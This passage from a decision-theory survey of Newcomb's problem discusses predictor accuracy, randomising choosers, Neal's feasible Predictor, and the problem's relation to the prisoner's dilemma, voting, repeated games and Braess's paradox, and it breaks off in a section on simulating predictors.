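These calculations need both p and q, but most versions of the problem give only a single success rate for the Predictor. As Neal reports, Isaac Levi objected in 1975 that a high overall success rate does not determine either value. Suppose that 99% of people take both boxes and the Predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. It will be right 99% of the time without being able to distinguish one-boxers from two-boxers. The opaque box is always empty, so p and q are both zero, and EDT and CDT both recommend taking two boxes. Levi concluded that the usual statement of the problem leaves its solution indeterminate.

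The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, made much the same assumption when he first heard the problem. He thought that almost everyone would obviously take both boxes, so a Predictor could be right about 90% of the time by always predicting that choice. He later acknowledged that he was wrong about how people choose.

A poor overall record can be just as misleading. Suppose that 90% of people take both boxes, and the Predictor recognises every one-boxer but only 40% of the two-boxers. It is right 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. Yet p is 1 and q is 0.6, so EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $601,000. Lewis's average is not misleading in either case, because it gives the two kinds of chooser equal weight however common they are. It is 0.5 for the Predictor that always forecasts two-boxing and 0.7 for this one.

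Neal replies to Levi that it is natural to require the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers, since the story is about the Predictor's skill and not about how many people of each kind take part. That repairs the problem, but Levi is still right that a chooser who knows only that the Predictor has been right 99 times in 100 can't yet apply EDT, because she also needs to know how accurate it was for each kind of chooser.

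Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb’s paradox*, derives p and q from what the Predictor knows. His Predictor starts from the same prior beliefs as the chooser and has all her evidence, perhaps with more besides. It works out a probability ω that she will one-box, then fills the box with exactly that probability. Let s be her own probability that she will one-box, and let σ² be the variance of ω as she sees it, which measures how far she expects the Predictor's extra evidence to move its estimate away from hers. Hoang shows that

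- p = s + σ²/s
- q = s − σ²/(1 − s)

so p − q = σ²/(s(1 − s)). If the Predictor knows no more than she does, σ² is zero and she should prefer two boxes. If it is almost certain to know what she will do, the ratio is close to 1 and she should prefer one. Hoang describes these preferences as counterfactual, but he compares expected rewards conditional on each act, so they are EDT's preferences.

The Predictor's advantage can be tiny. Suppose the chooser thinks she is 50% likely to one-box, and expects the Predictor to estimate this probability as either 52% or 48%, with equal probability. Then σ² is 0.0004 and p − q is 0.0016, which is enough for EDT to recommend one box.

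### Choosers who toss coins

The chooser can also introduce chance by letting a coin decide. Under Nozick's rule, the box stays empty if she does. Neal sees no good reason for this rule, and compares it to leaving the box empty whenever the chooser's reasoning involves logarithms.

Some rule about randomising is necessary, though. Let s now be the chance of one-boxing that the chooser deliberately sets, and suppose the Predictor can detect s and fills the box whenever one-boxing is more likely than two-boxing. A chooser who sets s at 0.51 is then sure of the million and has a 49% chance of the extra thousand. Her plan has an expected value of $1,000,490, which is more than she would get by one-boxing for certain.

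The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in the blog post *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, closes this loophole with a Predictor that matches the odds. If the chooser will one-box with probability s, it fills the box with probability s. The coin that fills the box and the coin that decides for her are independent, so her expected payoff is

Ms² + (M + T)s(1 − s) + T(1 − s)² = Ms + T(1 − s).

The expected payoff is highest when s, the probability of one-boxing, is 1. An even chance of each act is worth $500,500, about half as much as one-boxing for certain. Under CDT, the chooser's current choice of s doesn't affect the probability that the box is full, so the chooser should set s to 0 to guarantee the extra $1,000. Aaronson concludes that the chooser is "stuck with the same paradox as before".

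The box's contents match her act with probability s² + (1 − s)², which falls to one half when s is one half. That is below Lewis's threshold, but under EDT she should still raise s, because the Predictor tracks her plan perfectly.

Once she knows her plan, her act carries no further evidence. In Neal's example, half the people in a population one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A Predictor that can tell the groups apart forecasts one-boxing for the first and two-boxing for the second, and is right 80% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. But someone who knows she has settled on 0.8 can infer that the box is full. For her, p and q are both 1, and EDT recommends taking both boxes whatever her coin shows. With Aaronson's Predictor, too, EDT favours one-boxing only while she is still choosing s.

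### A Predictor drawn at random

In *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, a puzzle posted on an online forum, the Predictor runs a randomly drawn program instead of examining the chooser. The program, *a*, comes from a huge but finite set. Each program in the set has its own number, reads a pair of numbers, and answers "take 1 box" or "take 2 boxes". The Predictor runs *a* with *a*'s number in both places and puts the million in the opaque box if *a* takes one box. A program *b* from the same set then makes the choice and receives the money. It reads its own number and *a*'s, so it can tell whether *a* and *b* are the same program.

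Suppose the numbers are equal. Most people will say that *b* should now take one box, since the Predictor has just run the same program on the same input. But a programmer should have written *b* to take both boxes in this case, because the Predictor's draw doesn't depend on which program the programmer submits. A program that always takes both boxes therefore earns $1,000 more when the numbers are equal and loses nothing otherwise.

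One reply to the post checks this with a set of only two programs, *b* and *c*, which both two-box when the numbers differ and make opposite choices when the numbers are equal. The Predictor is equally likely to draw either program. If *b* one-boxes on equal numbers, it gets $1,000,000 when the Predictor draws *b* and $1,000 when it draws *c*, which two-boxes when run on its own number, so *b* averages $500,500. If *b* two-boxes on equal numbers, it gets $1,000 when the Predictor draws *b* and $1,001,000 when it draws *c*, so it averages $501,000.

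This looks like the coin-tossing Predictor with a tiny e, since the Predictor has a very small chance of drawing *b*. But here p − q is exactly zero before the draw, because the set contains a fixed number of programs that one-box on their own number, and the programmer cannot add to them by submitting one. As another reply explains, every program has an "evil twin" that does the reverse and is just as likely to be drawn. If *a* and *b* are the same program, however, p − q is 1.

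So the answer depends on whether one conditions on the match. The post presents this as a difficulty for updateless choice. Following the policy that looked best before the draw means taking two boxes, but imagining that one controls the program wherever it runs, as in FDT, seems to favour taking a single box. Several readers thought the conflict came from switching between the two probability distributions. If the policy is chosen before the draw, the Predictor has no skill and two-boxing is right, whereas treating the match as given replaces that Predictor with an infallible one.

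### Neal's feasible Predictor

The accuracy threshold is so low that a real case would not need an uncannily accurate Predictor. Bermúdez challenges others to describe such a case in full, and Neal answers with a Predictor that sorts people into categories. It relies on the fact that groups differ, on average, in almost everything they do.

One of his example categories is people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Each of these four attributes can be present or absent, which gives 16 categories. An attribute can help predict a choice without influencing it. Height, for example, is evidence of a person's sex, which may be related to how people choose.

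The Predictor needs to know how common each category is and what share of its members would take one box. It can find the first by sampling. The second is harder to find because people's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money at stake. Neal's Predictor therefore stages trial runs in which people believe they face the real problem. It has no record of correct predictions yet, so it has to invent one, perhaps by bribing people to say that it predicted their choices correctly.

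Next, the Predictor checks whether the choices it has observed would allow the accuracy it claimed. If not, it claims a lower figure and tries again with new people, until the claimed accuracy matches what it can achieve. Neal admits that there might be no match above 0.5005, but he sees little reason to think that people become harder to predict when they believe the Predictor is less accurate.

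A Predictor that forecasts the majority choice in each category of people may not be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% would one-box, and 20% are in a category where 55% would. Forecasting the majority choice in each category makes the Predictor right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To equalize these rates, it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a randomly selected 13.9% of the larger one, which makes it right about 77.0% of each group. An example with three categories reaches 70.7%.

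Neal invented the proportions in these examples, so the accuracies only illustrate the method. In the first example, adjusting the Predictor to have equal accuracy weakens the conflict between EDT and CDT, because it lowers p − q from about 0.63 under the majority rule to 0.54.

More attributes should improve the forecasts, but just twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million categories. Neal suggests fitting a statistical model that includes only pairwise interactions between attributes, which needs 231 parameters. The Predictor could then group people by their estimated probability of one-boxing and use a fresh sample to measure how each group actually chooses.

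The only real data Neal discusses come from an experiment published in 1992 by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 participants that a computer program had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their choice between one box and two. Supposedly, 92% of previous one-boxers had found the larger prize, compared with 17% of two-boxers. Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box.

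The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a simple rule, based on participants' earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar, and participants had little time to think. The experiment makes moderate accuracy plausible, but nobody has yet built and tested Neal's Predictor.

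### What the chooser may know

Bermúdez's challenge was also about the chooser's beliefs. The chooser knows a great deal about herself, and some of what she knows may make the Predictor's general record irrelevant to her.

Neal finds this fault in a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger. An oracle who is right 99% of the time asks a woman only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. She knows that nearly all her fellow students two-box, so she can work out that the box is empty before she chooses. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so EDT also recommends taking both. The same thing happens whenever a chooser knows both her category and how often the Predictor predicts one-boxing for people in that category.

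If she doesn't know her category, she can know everything else about the method and still trust the Predictor's accuracy. People usually know their height and birthplace, but may not know their brain volume or whether they carry a gene variant. She may also know her category but have no idea how its members choose. Neal works through such cases for a Predictor that is 70% accurate overall. If the two categories are equal in size and she starts with the same beliefs about each, she should still think the Predictor is 70% likely to be right about her. If the categories contain 80% and 20% of people, and she starts by regarding every possible one-boxing rate in each as equally likely, the probability is 71.7% if she is in the larger category and 63.1% if she is in the smaller.

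Private facts about herself make a bigger difference. In one example, she also knows that she has a characteristic that 20% of people share and the Predictor ignores, so her confidence that it is right about her should drop to about 56%. While deliberating, she might even think of an unusual argument for two-boxing and doubt that anyone could have foreseen it from her category. Neal suggests that the Predictor could reduce this danger by keeping its categories secret or making them narrow enough that her supposedly unusual features are common within them.

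Neal counts a change in the chooser's confidence in the Predictor as a departure from the ideal problem, but EDT and CDT can still conflict when that change is large. In the least favourable case he tabulates, the chooser has strong opinions about how people in her category choose. She thinks the Predictor is 76.9% likely to be right if she takes one box and only 28.7% likely if she takes two. That makes p 0.769 and q 0.713, so p − q is 0.056, which is 56 times the difference required for EDT to recommend one box.

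Neal has met much of Bermúdez's challenge. He describes the procedure in detail and shows how a chooser could reasonably arrive at the required probabilities. He doesn't show that people already face Newcomb's problem in ordinary life, and he accepts that whether his scheme would work in practice is an empirical question. His argument requires only that we can imagine such a case without magic or future technology.

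### Two boxes, and the one-boxer's answer

Neal thinks people should see that taking both boxes is right once they can picture how the Predictor works. (He discusses near-perfect prediction separately, and thinks it would require simulating the chooser's thoughts.) He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and ancestry. The Predictor is right 80% of the time, and might use church membership lists, library records or restaurant bills. As the chooser reaches for both boxes, she expects the opaque one to be empty. The explanation must be some common cause of her choice and of the choices the Predictor has studied, though she can't tell which.

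Neal argues that if she knew the cause, she would see that it gave her no reason to leave the thousand behind. Two-boxing is better for each possible cause, so it is also better when she doesn't know which one is real. He suspects that many people resist this conclusion because there are too many possible causes to picture. He borrows Shafir and Tversky's term "quasi-magical thinking" for the tendency, under uncertainty, to act as if one's choice could affect something already settled.

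The philosopher John Pollock made a similar argument with a single cause. Suppose the Predictor bases its prediction on a gene, and a test can tell the chooser which variant she has and therefore what is in the box. Pollock thought it uncontroversial that she should take both boxes after either result. He concluded that she should also take both without the test, and that paying $500 for the test would be a waste.

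Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejected that step in 2014. The chooser's act is evidence about the contents of the box before the test but not after it, so she is "facing different problems" and may rationally act differently in them. Assuming that only a change in her causal knowledge could matter would beg the question against EDT. Ahmed is right that the two situations are not equivalent for EDT, since with an 80% accurate Predictor, p − q is 0.6 before the test and zero after it. Neal's argument from the possible causes relies on the same step as Pollock's, so it will persuade only those who already doubt that evidence without influence is a reason to act.

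Still, the test poses some difficulty for EDT. Suppose the chooser thinks the box is 50% likely to be full, and that agreeing to the test is no evidence about whether it is. If she takes the test and then both boxes, she expects $501,000. Refusing the test and taking one box is worth $800,000 under EDT, so she should refuse the test even if it is free. If she is already almost certain that she will one-box, however, she thinks the box is about 80% likely to be full, and taking the test and then both boxes is worth about $801,000. Under EDT, she should then pay the $500 for the test, although she will take both boxes whatever the result.

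Neal directs his argument at evidential one-boxers. FDT would probably recommend taking both boxes with his Predictor, as CDT does, because it counts only correlations that run through the decision procedure. Whether the chooser took a philosophy course is more closely related to her reasoning than her height or birthplace is, but knowing that she took one is far from running that procedure.

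## Replacing the Predictor with another person

If two people are alike, one's choice is evidence of what the other will choose. Another person can therefore replace the Predictor without forecasting anything, as long as her own choice determines whether the chooser gets the large prize. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player fills this role for the other. In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, Brams (1975) called the game a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem, based on its payoffs. Lewis (1979) claimed that the two are the same problem, or more precisely that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

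### Lewis's prisoners

Lewis replaced the prison sentences with money. Two people in separate rooms can each take $1,000 from a transparent box or decline it. Declining earns a person nothing but puts $1,000,000 in the other person's opaque box. Each cell of the table lists the first prisoner's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second prisoner declines | Second prisoner takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
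| First prisoner declines | $1,000,000; $1,000,000 | $0; $1,001,000 |
| First prisoner takes the $1,000 | $1,001,000; $0 | $1,000; $1,000 |

Each prisoner's payoffs are those in Newcomb's table, with declining in place of one-boxing and taking in place of two-boxing.

Many ordinary prisoner's dilemmas have the same form. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) gives a version in which two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and nine years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing takes one year off a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does, and the other's silence takes off nine. If every year in prison is equally bad, this is Newcomb's problem with r = 1/9.

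The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a milder case. Bill and Rose each own a cap and can keep it or give it to the other. For each of them, keeping their own cap is always worth 1 and receiving the other's is worth k, so r = 1/k. If k is 2, EDT recommends giving only when p exceeds q by more than 0.5.

Other prisoner's dilemmas match the two-box problem less closely. Suppose a player gets 3 points if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Defecting then earns 2 extra points if the other player cooperates but only 1 if the other defects. No rescaling can make those bonuses equal, so this game is not strictly equivalent to any version of the two-box problem, even for CDT. It still produces the same kind of conflict, because by the general inequality for dominant acts, EDT prefers cooperating when 3(p −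 q) is greater than 1 + q, while CDT always prefers defecting.

### From a prediction to a prisoner

After matching the payoffs, Lewis still had to remove the Predictor. He described each problem by three conditions. First, the chooser can take or leave $1,000. Second, she may also receive $1,000,000, but nothing she does now affects whether she gets it. Only the third condition differs between the problems, and Lewis changed it in stages.

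| She receives the million if and only if ... | What Lewis drops or changes |
|---|---|
| someone predicts that she will decline the $1,000 | Nothing: this is Newcomb's problem |
| a potentially predictive process has an outcome that could justify predicting that she will decline | The order of events, and the need for anyone to make a prediction |
| her replica declines his $1,000 | Every predictive process except simulation |
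| the other prisoner declines his $1,000 | The need for a close likeness |

The first change removes the requirement that the prediction come before the choice. Lewis argued that predicting in advance is just one way to ensure that the choice doesn't influence the prediction. The process could also run during the choice or afterwards. This makes no difference to EDT as long as p and q stay the same, and none to CDT as long as the choice still doesn't influence the prediction. Wolpert and Benford (2013) go further, treating the order as irrelevant without ruling out such influence.

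The problem also doesn't require anyone to make a prediction. A computer could send a pulse of current to a machine that fills the box, without anybody forming a belief about what the chooser will do. This description is still enough to apply EDT and CDT, but not FDT. A test for a hidden gene and a model of the chooser's reasoning are both potentially predictive, and FDT may recommend different acts depending on which one the computer uses.

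Lewis then limited the process to simulation, which predicts what someone will do by putting a replica of her in a replica of her situation and seeing what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a small working model, a pattern of bits in a computer or some beads on an abacus. If the replica goes through the chooser's own reasoning, this stage restores what FDT needs.

Finally, the replica can be a poor one. Its average reliability only has to exceed Lewis's threshold of 0.5005, and the easiest replica of a person to find is another person in the same predicament. Lewis concluded that each prisoner is a replica of the other. Using a poorer replica narrows the gap between p and q, which changes the problem for EDT but not its recommendation, provided p − q is still greater than r. The problem stays the same for CDT. FDT's answer depends on why the two people are alike, because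 people with similar upbringings may make the same choice even though neither one's reasoning is a model of the other's.

The argument shows that prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems in Lewis's broad sense, but not that every Newcomb problem is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, Sobel (1991) holds that only those in which the Predictor also prefers correctly predicting one-boxing to correctly predicting two-boxing are prisoner's dilemmas.

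Lewis's prisoners also differ from someone alone with two boxes because a prisoner who takes the thousand costs the other a million. Lewis could ignore this because he assumed that each prisoner cares only about his own money. Neal makes the same assumption explicit, calls such prisoners psychopathic, and suspects that much of people's discomfort with defecting is moral. If so, someone who would leave the thousand for the other prisoner's sake need not agree with one-boxers.

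### Twins

The prisoner's dilemma most resembles Newcomb's problem when the prisoners are exact replicas. Nozick had already discussed a version with twins in 1969. It seems that the twins must both take the $1,000 or both decline it, and each would rather have $1,000,000 than $1,000. Lewis recommended taking the $1,000 even if a prisoner is certain that both will act alike, because her choice doesn't causally affect the other's. In his view, people who take one box because the Predictor is reliable and people who decline the $1,000 because their partner is similar hold "one opinion in two guises".

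Leslie (1991) argues that such a choice is more than evidence. He imagines a symmetrical universe with a double of himself in the other half. By firmly deciding to throw stones, he can make it certain that his double will throw stones too, even though he doesn't cause the double to do so. This is close to FDT's idea that a chooser fixes the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs. A causal decision theorist can accept this certainty but reply that it is no reason to give up $1,000, because her choice still doesn't cause her double's.

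Lewis compared only two conceptions of rationality, and his claim that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem fails for updateless CDT. An agent following that theory takes one box when the Predictor has examined the agent, but defects against a twin with the same code.

Experimenters have also had real twins play the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, twins cooperate more often than strangers do, but there seems to be no suggestion that these arguments are the reason.

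### Alike for separate reasons

Howard Sobel objected to Lewis in 1985 that two prisoners can be almost certain to act alike even if neither one's choice is evidence about the other's, as Badici recounts. Sobel's prisoners are nearly certain that they will both take the thousand or both decline it. A Newcomb problem with a nearly infallible Predictor requires more than this. If a prisoner declines, she must be nearly certain that the other declines, and if she takes the thousand, she must be nearly certain that the other takes it.

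Suppose a prisoner is 99% sure that she will take the thousand, because she knows her own habits. She is also 99% sure that the other prisoner will take it, because a mutual acquaintance has told her about his habits. If she treats the two choices as independent, the probability that they act alike is 0.99² + 0.01², or 0.9802. But the probability that he declines is 0.01 both given that she declines (p) and given that she takes the thousand (q), so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take it.

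The table compares her with two other prisoners. The first also expects that she and her counterpart will both take the thousand, but thinks their choices are slightly linked. She assigns a probability of 0.98 to both taking it, 0.002 to both declining, and 0.009 to each of the two cases where only one takes it. The second has a near-perfect twin and has no idea what either of them will do.

| First prisoner's beliefs | Probability of acting alike | p | q | Average reliability | EDT recommends |
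|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.500 | Taking |
| Slightly linked choices | 0.982 | 0.182 | 0.009 | 0.586 | Declining |
| Near-perfect twin | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.990 | Declining |

The probability of acting alike is almost the same in every row, so it is a poor guide to whether EDT and CDT conflict. When the choices are slightly linked, declining is only weak evidence that the other prisoner declines, but EDT still values declining at about $182,000 and taking at about $10,000.

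Badici accepts Sobel's examples but denies that they refute Lewis, because a reliable replica must reason similarly and Sobel's condition requires only similar decisions. Lewis's measure supports this defence, because it gives Sobel's prisoner a reliability of 0.5, no better than a coin toss. But for EDT, her problem is equivalent to one in which the Predictor forecasts two-boxing for nearly everybody, as in Levi's objection to the usual statement of Newcomb's problem, rather than one with a skilled Predictor. CDT treats these two problems the same way, so Sobel's objection shows only that confidence that the prisoners will act alike is not enough for equivalence under EDT.

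### Do all four outcomes have to be possible?

In 2013, Bermúdez argued that nothing can be a genuine prisoner's dilemma and a Newcomb problem at once. Badici divides his argument into two claims:

1. A prisoner faces a Newcomb problem only if she is highly confident that she and the other prisoner are similar enough to simulate each other.
2. Anyone with that confidence regards two of the four outcomes, those where the prisoners choose differently, as practically impossible. She then can't believe that she is in a prisoner's dilemma, which presents her with four outcomes to take seriously.

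The first claim comes from a reading of Lewis's condition about a "potentially predictive process". The chooser gets her million in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other prisoner declines, and in Newcomb's problem if and only if the process has a favourable outcome. Bermúdez thought that Lewis could move from one statement to the other only if these two conditions always coincide and the chooser is confident that they do.

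Badici replies that Lewis meant only that some such process exists. The other prisoner's choice is itself a potentially predictive process, though perhaps a poor one, so it doesn't have to match a second process. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, had also defended Lewis against Bermúdez.

A numerical example supports Badici on this point. Suppose a prisoner is evenly undecided between taking and declining, and thinks the other prisoner is 60% likely to do whatever she does. She gives each matching outcome a probability of 30% and each mismatch 20%, so she can take all four outcomes seriously. Under EDT, declining is worth $600,000 and taking is worth $401,000, so EDT recommends declining, while CDT recommends taking.

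Bermúdez's second claim is doubtful even for near-perfect replicas. If very unlikely outcomes could be left out of a problem, Newcomb's problem with a nearly infallible Predictor would also lose two of its outcomes. Two-boxers could then no longer appeal to dominance, which compares the acts in every state, however unlikely.

On Badici's reading, though, Lewis's condition is too weak to guarantee a conflict between EDT and CDT, because it requires only some potentially predictive process. Badici says that the prisoners need to know only that both are rational and in symmetrical positions. But a prisoner who is sure that rational people take the thousand would expect the other to take it whatever she did herself, so she would be in the same position as Sobel's prisoner.

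Badici accepts that some prisoner's dilemmas involve no conflict, and that these aren't Newcomb problems if a Newcomb problem must involve one, as Bermúdez requires. With some payoffs, a conflict arises only if the reliability is high. If the large prize is $1,100 and the small one $1,000, the reliability has to exceed 0.9545.

### Choosing against another chooser

Bermúdez later gave a different argument, based on a distinction between parametric and strategic choice. In a parametric choice, the environment fixes everything except the chooser's act. In a strategic choice, what is rational for each player depends partly on what is rational for the others. Bermúdez classed the prisoner's dilemma as strategic and Newcomb's problem as parametric, because he thought the Predictor isn't really a player. It practically knows what the chooser will do, makes no choice of its own, and has no preferences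 about the outcome.

Badici disputes all three points, replying that even a reliable Predictor may not know what the chooser will do, that it could make a different prediction, and that it presumably prefers true predictions to false ones. But that preference doesn't make the Predictor much like a prisoner. A prisoner gains $1,000 by taking it whatever the other prisoner does, while a Predictor that wants to be right has no dominant act, because its best prediction depends on what the chooser does.

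A simpler answer to Bermúdez is that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, defecting is dominant for both players, so each needs to know only her own payoffs to see the case for it. She doesn't have to work out what the other player would think rational, and can treat his choice as a fixed but unknown state, as both EDT and CDT do. Neal dismisses the objection as a dispute about terminology that has no bearing on what the prisoners should do.

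### Likeness without a personal prediction

Neal agrees that the prisoner's dilemma can bring EDT and CDT into conflict, but he doesn't think the other prisoner is much like the standard Predictor. In his version, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Each can now cancel that payment and send $1,000 to herself instead. Sue may be a fair simulation of Alice, but she simulates Mary, or any other embezzler of the same type, equally well. Her choice would therefore support the same prediction about all of them, whereas the standard Predictor examines each person and makes a separate prediction. For this reason, Neal compares the dilemma to his impersonal problem, where the box is full if most of the population takes one box.

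Alice's choice can be evidence about Sue's even if they have never met. Suppose they belong to a population in which some unknown share of people cooperate. Alice's prior knowledge is equivalent to having seen 2a people in this situation, of whom a cooperated and a defected. Her own choice adds one more case, so

- p = (a + 1)/(2a + 1)
- q = a/(2a + 1)

and p − q = 1/(2a + 1). If she has seen one person cooperate and one defect, p is 2/3 and q is 1/3, and EDT recommends cooperating by a wide margin. It continues to do so until she has the equivalent of 1,000 earlier cases.

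If she knew the exact share of cooperators, she would learn nothing about Sue from her own choice, since p and q would both equal that share. Similarly, someone who watched many randomly paired embezzlers would see that cooperators were paired with other cooperators no more often than defectors were, and ended up $1,000 poorer than defectors on average. With a skilled Predictor, by contrast, an observer would see that one-boxers find a full box more often than two-boxers do.

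This difference affects how a chooser can learn p and q, but it doesn't make the problems different for EDT if her probabilities are the same in both. It doesn't affect CDT either, but it could matter for FDT, because Alice and Sue can belong to the same population without following the same decision procedure.

Alice might also notice her inclination to take the thousand before she decides. If that inclination is all she shares with Sue, she will learn nothing more about Sue from her decision. Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, answers that the two may share a process of deliberation. Alice could know every belief and desire that went into it and still not know its outcome until she decided.

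Neal doubts that people would react to the two problems the same way, even when the numbers match. Suppose p is 0.2 and q is 0.1, which makes the average reliability 0.55. EDT values one-boxing at $200,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, but a one-boxer has to leave $1,000 behind while believing the opaque box is probably empty. Neal suspects people would be more willing to cooperate with an accomplice at these odds than to take one box.

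### Voting

An election is like a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, calls voting perhaps the most realistic problem of this kind, because a large electorate probably includes some people similar to any given voter. Ahmed also sees an analogy with Newcomb's problem, but Neal again thinks the impersonal problem is closer.

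Neal's example is a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote yes. Someone who wants it to pass can treat her own vote as evidence about how many others will turn out. If a win is worth $10,000 to her and voting costs her $10, r is 0.001. EDT recommends voting if her vote raises her probability of a win by more than 0.001. CDT recommends voting only if the chance that her vote decides the result exceeds 0.001.

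For CDT, voting is not exactly equivalent to Newcomb's problem, because a voter might cast the deciding vote. If the yes side is one vote short without her, she does better by voting, so staying at home is not dominant. In a large electorate, the chance of this is usually too small to change CDT's recommendation.

A single vote can provide stronger evidence than a choice in the two-person game. A prisoner who has seen 1,000 people split evenly has a p − q just below 0.001, so under EDT she should take the thousand. For a voter with the same knowledge about turnout, p − q is about 0.025, well above what EDT requires. The referendum depends only on whether the yes share exceeds one half, and she considers either result equally likely, so a slight change in her estimate of the share noticeably changes the probability of a win.

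All this assumes that voters are selfish. Neal cites work by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan showing that altruistic voters have an ordinary causal reason to vote. The chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks as the electorate grows, but the total benefit to other people grows in proportion.

Neal also describes an election in which EDT's recommendation looks much less attractive. A voter who supports the liberal candidate is both tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She thinks her decision to vote is evidence about turnout among conscientious people, most of whom support the conservative, but not about turnout among anyone else. EDT recommends that she stay home, because her voting would be evidence that the conservative will do better. CDT would probably recommend the same because voting takes effort. If it took almost none,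 CDT might recommend voting while EDT still recommended staying home.

### Playing more than once

Playing repeatedly gives prisoners a different reason to cooperate. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, uses Lewis's identification to argue that a chooser should take both boxes if she plays once, but only one box if she plays an indefinite number of times. He thinks this helps explain the intuitions on both sides.

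The case for cooperating in a repeated game depends on what the other player will do later. Suppose there is a probability d of another round after each one. Both players decline the thousand until one of them takes it, and from then on both take it in every round. A player who always declines expects a total of M/(1 − d). One who takes the thousand now gets M + T in this round and T in each later one, for an expected total of M + T + dT/(1 − d). Always declining is better when

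dM > T,

or when d is greater than r. With Lewis's payoffs, even a 0.2% chance of another round is enough. This has the same form as EDT's condition, with d in place of p − q, but d measures how likely it is that the present choice will have consequences later.

Repeating the game can change what CDT recommends. If the Predictor fills each new box only when the chooser has taken one box in every earlier round, two-boxing causes the later boxes to be empty. EDT and CDT then both recommend one-boxing if another round is likely enough. If the Predictor ignores the chooser's record and examines her afresh each time, CDT still recommends two-boxing in each round, unless the act itself would change what the Predictor finds in the next examination.

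John Nash drew a similar distinction when he commented on an early experiment at the Rand Corporation in which two people played a prisoner's dilemma 100 times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noted that their failure to defect throughout didn't show that defecting in a single game would be irrational. Schmidt-Petri's explanation may be right about some one-boxers, who perhaps bring habits from repeated dealings to a one-time problem. But it doesn't answer those who accept EDT, because their argument for one-boxing doesn't rely on a later round.

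### Braess's paradox

In 1993 the philosopher Andrew Irvine claimed that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Braess's paradox, and that the paradox therefore solves the problem. In Braess's paradox, a new road makes everyone's journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel between two towns by either of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

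Someone then builds a link that takes no time to cross and lets a driver use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with every car on it, so using the link is quicker whatever the other drivers do. When they all use it, each journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, everyone chooses a dominant act and ends up worse off. The table shows one driver's journey time, ignoring her own car's effect on traffic.

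| | Other drivers keep to the old routes | Other drivers use the link |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps to an old route | 65 minutes | 85 minutes |
| She uses the link | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |

Using the link saves her 25 minutes in one state and 5 in the other. Since these savings differ, the problem is not strictly equivalent to the two-box version even for CDT, though CDT recommends the dominant act in both problems.

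For EDT, the comparison also requires a reason to treat one driver's choice as evidence about everyone else's, which a road network doesn't provide. Let p be a driver's probability that the others keep to the old routes given that she does, and q her probability that they do given that she uses the link. By the inequality for dominant acts, she should keep to an old route under EDT only if p is greater than 0.25 + 2q. If she thinks the other drivers choose independently of her, p equals q, and she should use the link under both theories.

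## Predictors that simulate the chooser

One of the Predictors in Lewis's argument about the prisoner's dilemma simulates the chooser with a replica. Lewis assumed that the chooser knows she isn't the replica. Neal finds it strange that writers on the problem imagined such detailed simulations without noticing that she might not know this. If the replica has her memories, thinks her thoughts and seems to see the same two boxes, she can't tell from her experience whether she is the replica or the original. This matters to a causal decision theorist because the replica chooses before the Predictor fills the real box, and its choice causes the box to be full or empty.

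### The calculation

Suppose the Predictor scans the chooser and runs one simulation of her deliberation, faster than real time. The Predictor puts the million in the real opaque box if the copy takes one box, and leaves the opaque box empty if the copy takes both. The simulation then ends, and the original makes her choice. Suppose also that the chooser thinks she is equally likely to be the copy or the original, and that either way she cares about the money the original will receive. Neal tabulates the original's money in four states.

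| | She is the original; the copy took one box | She is the original; the copy took both | She is the copy; the original will take one box | She is the copy; the original will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

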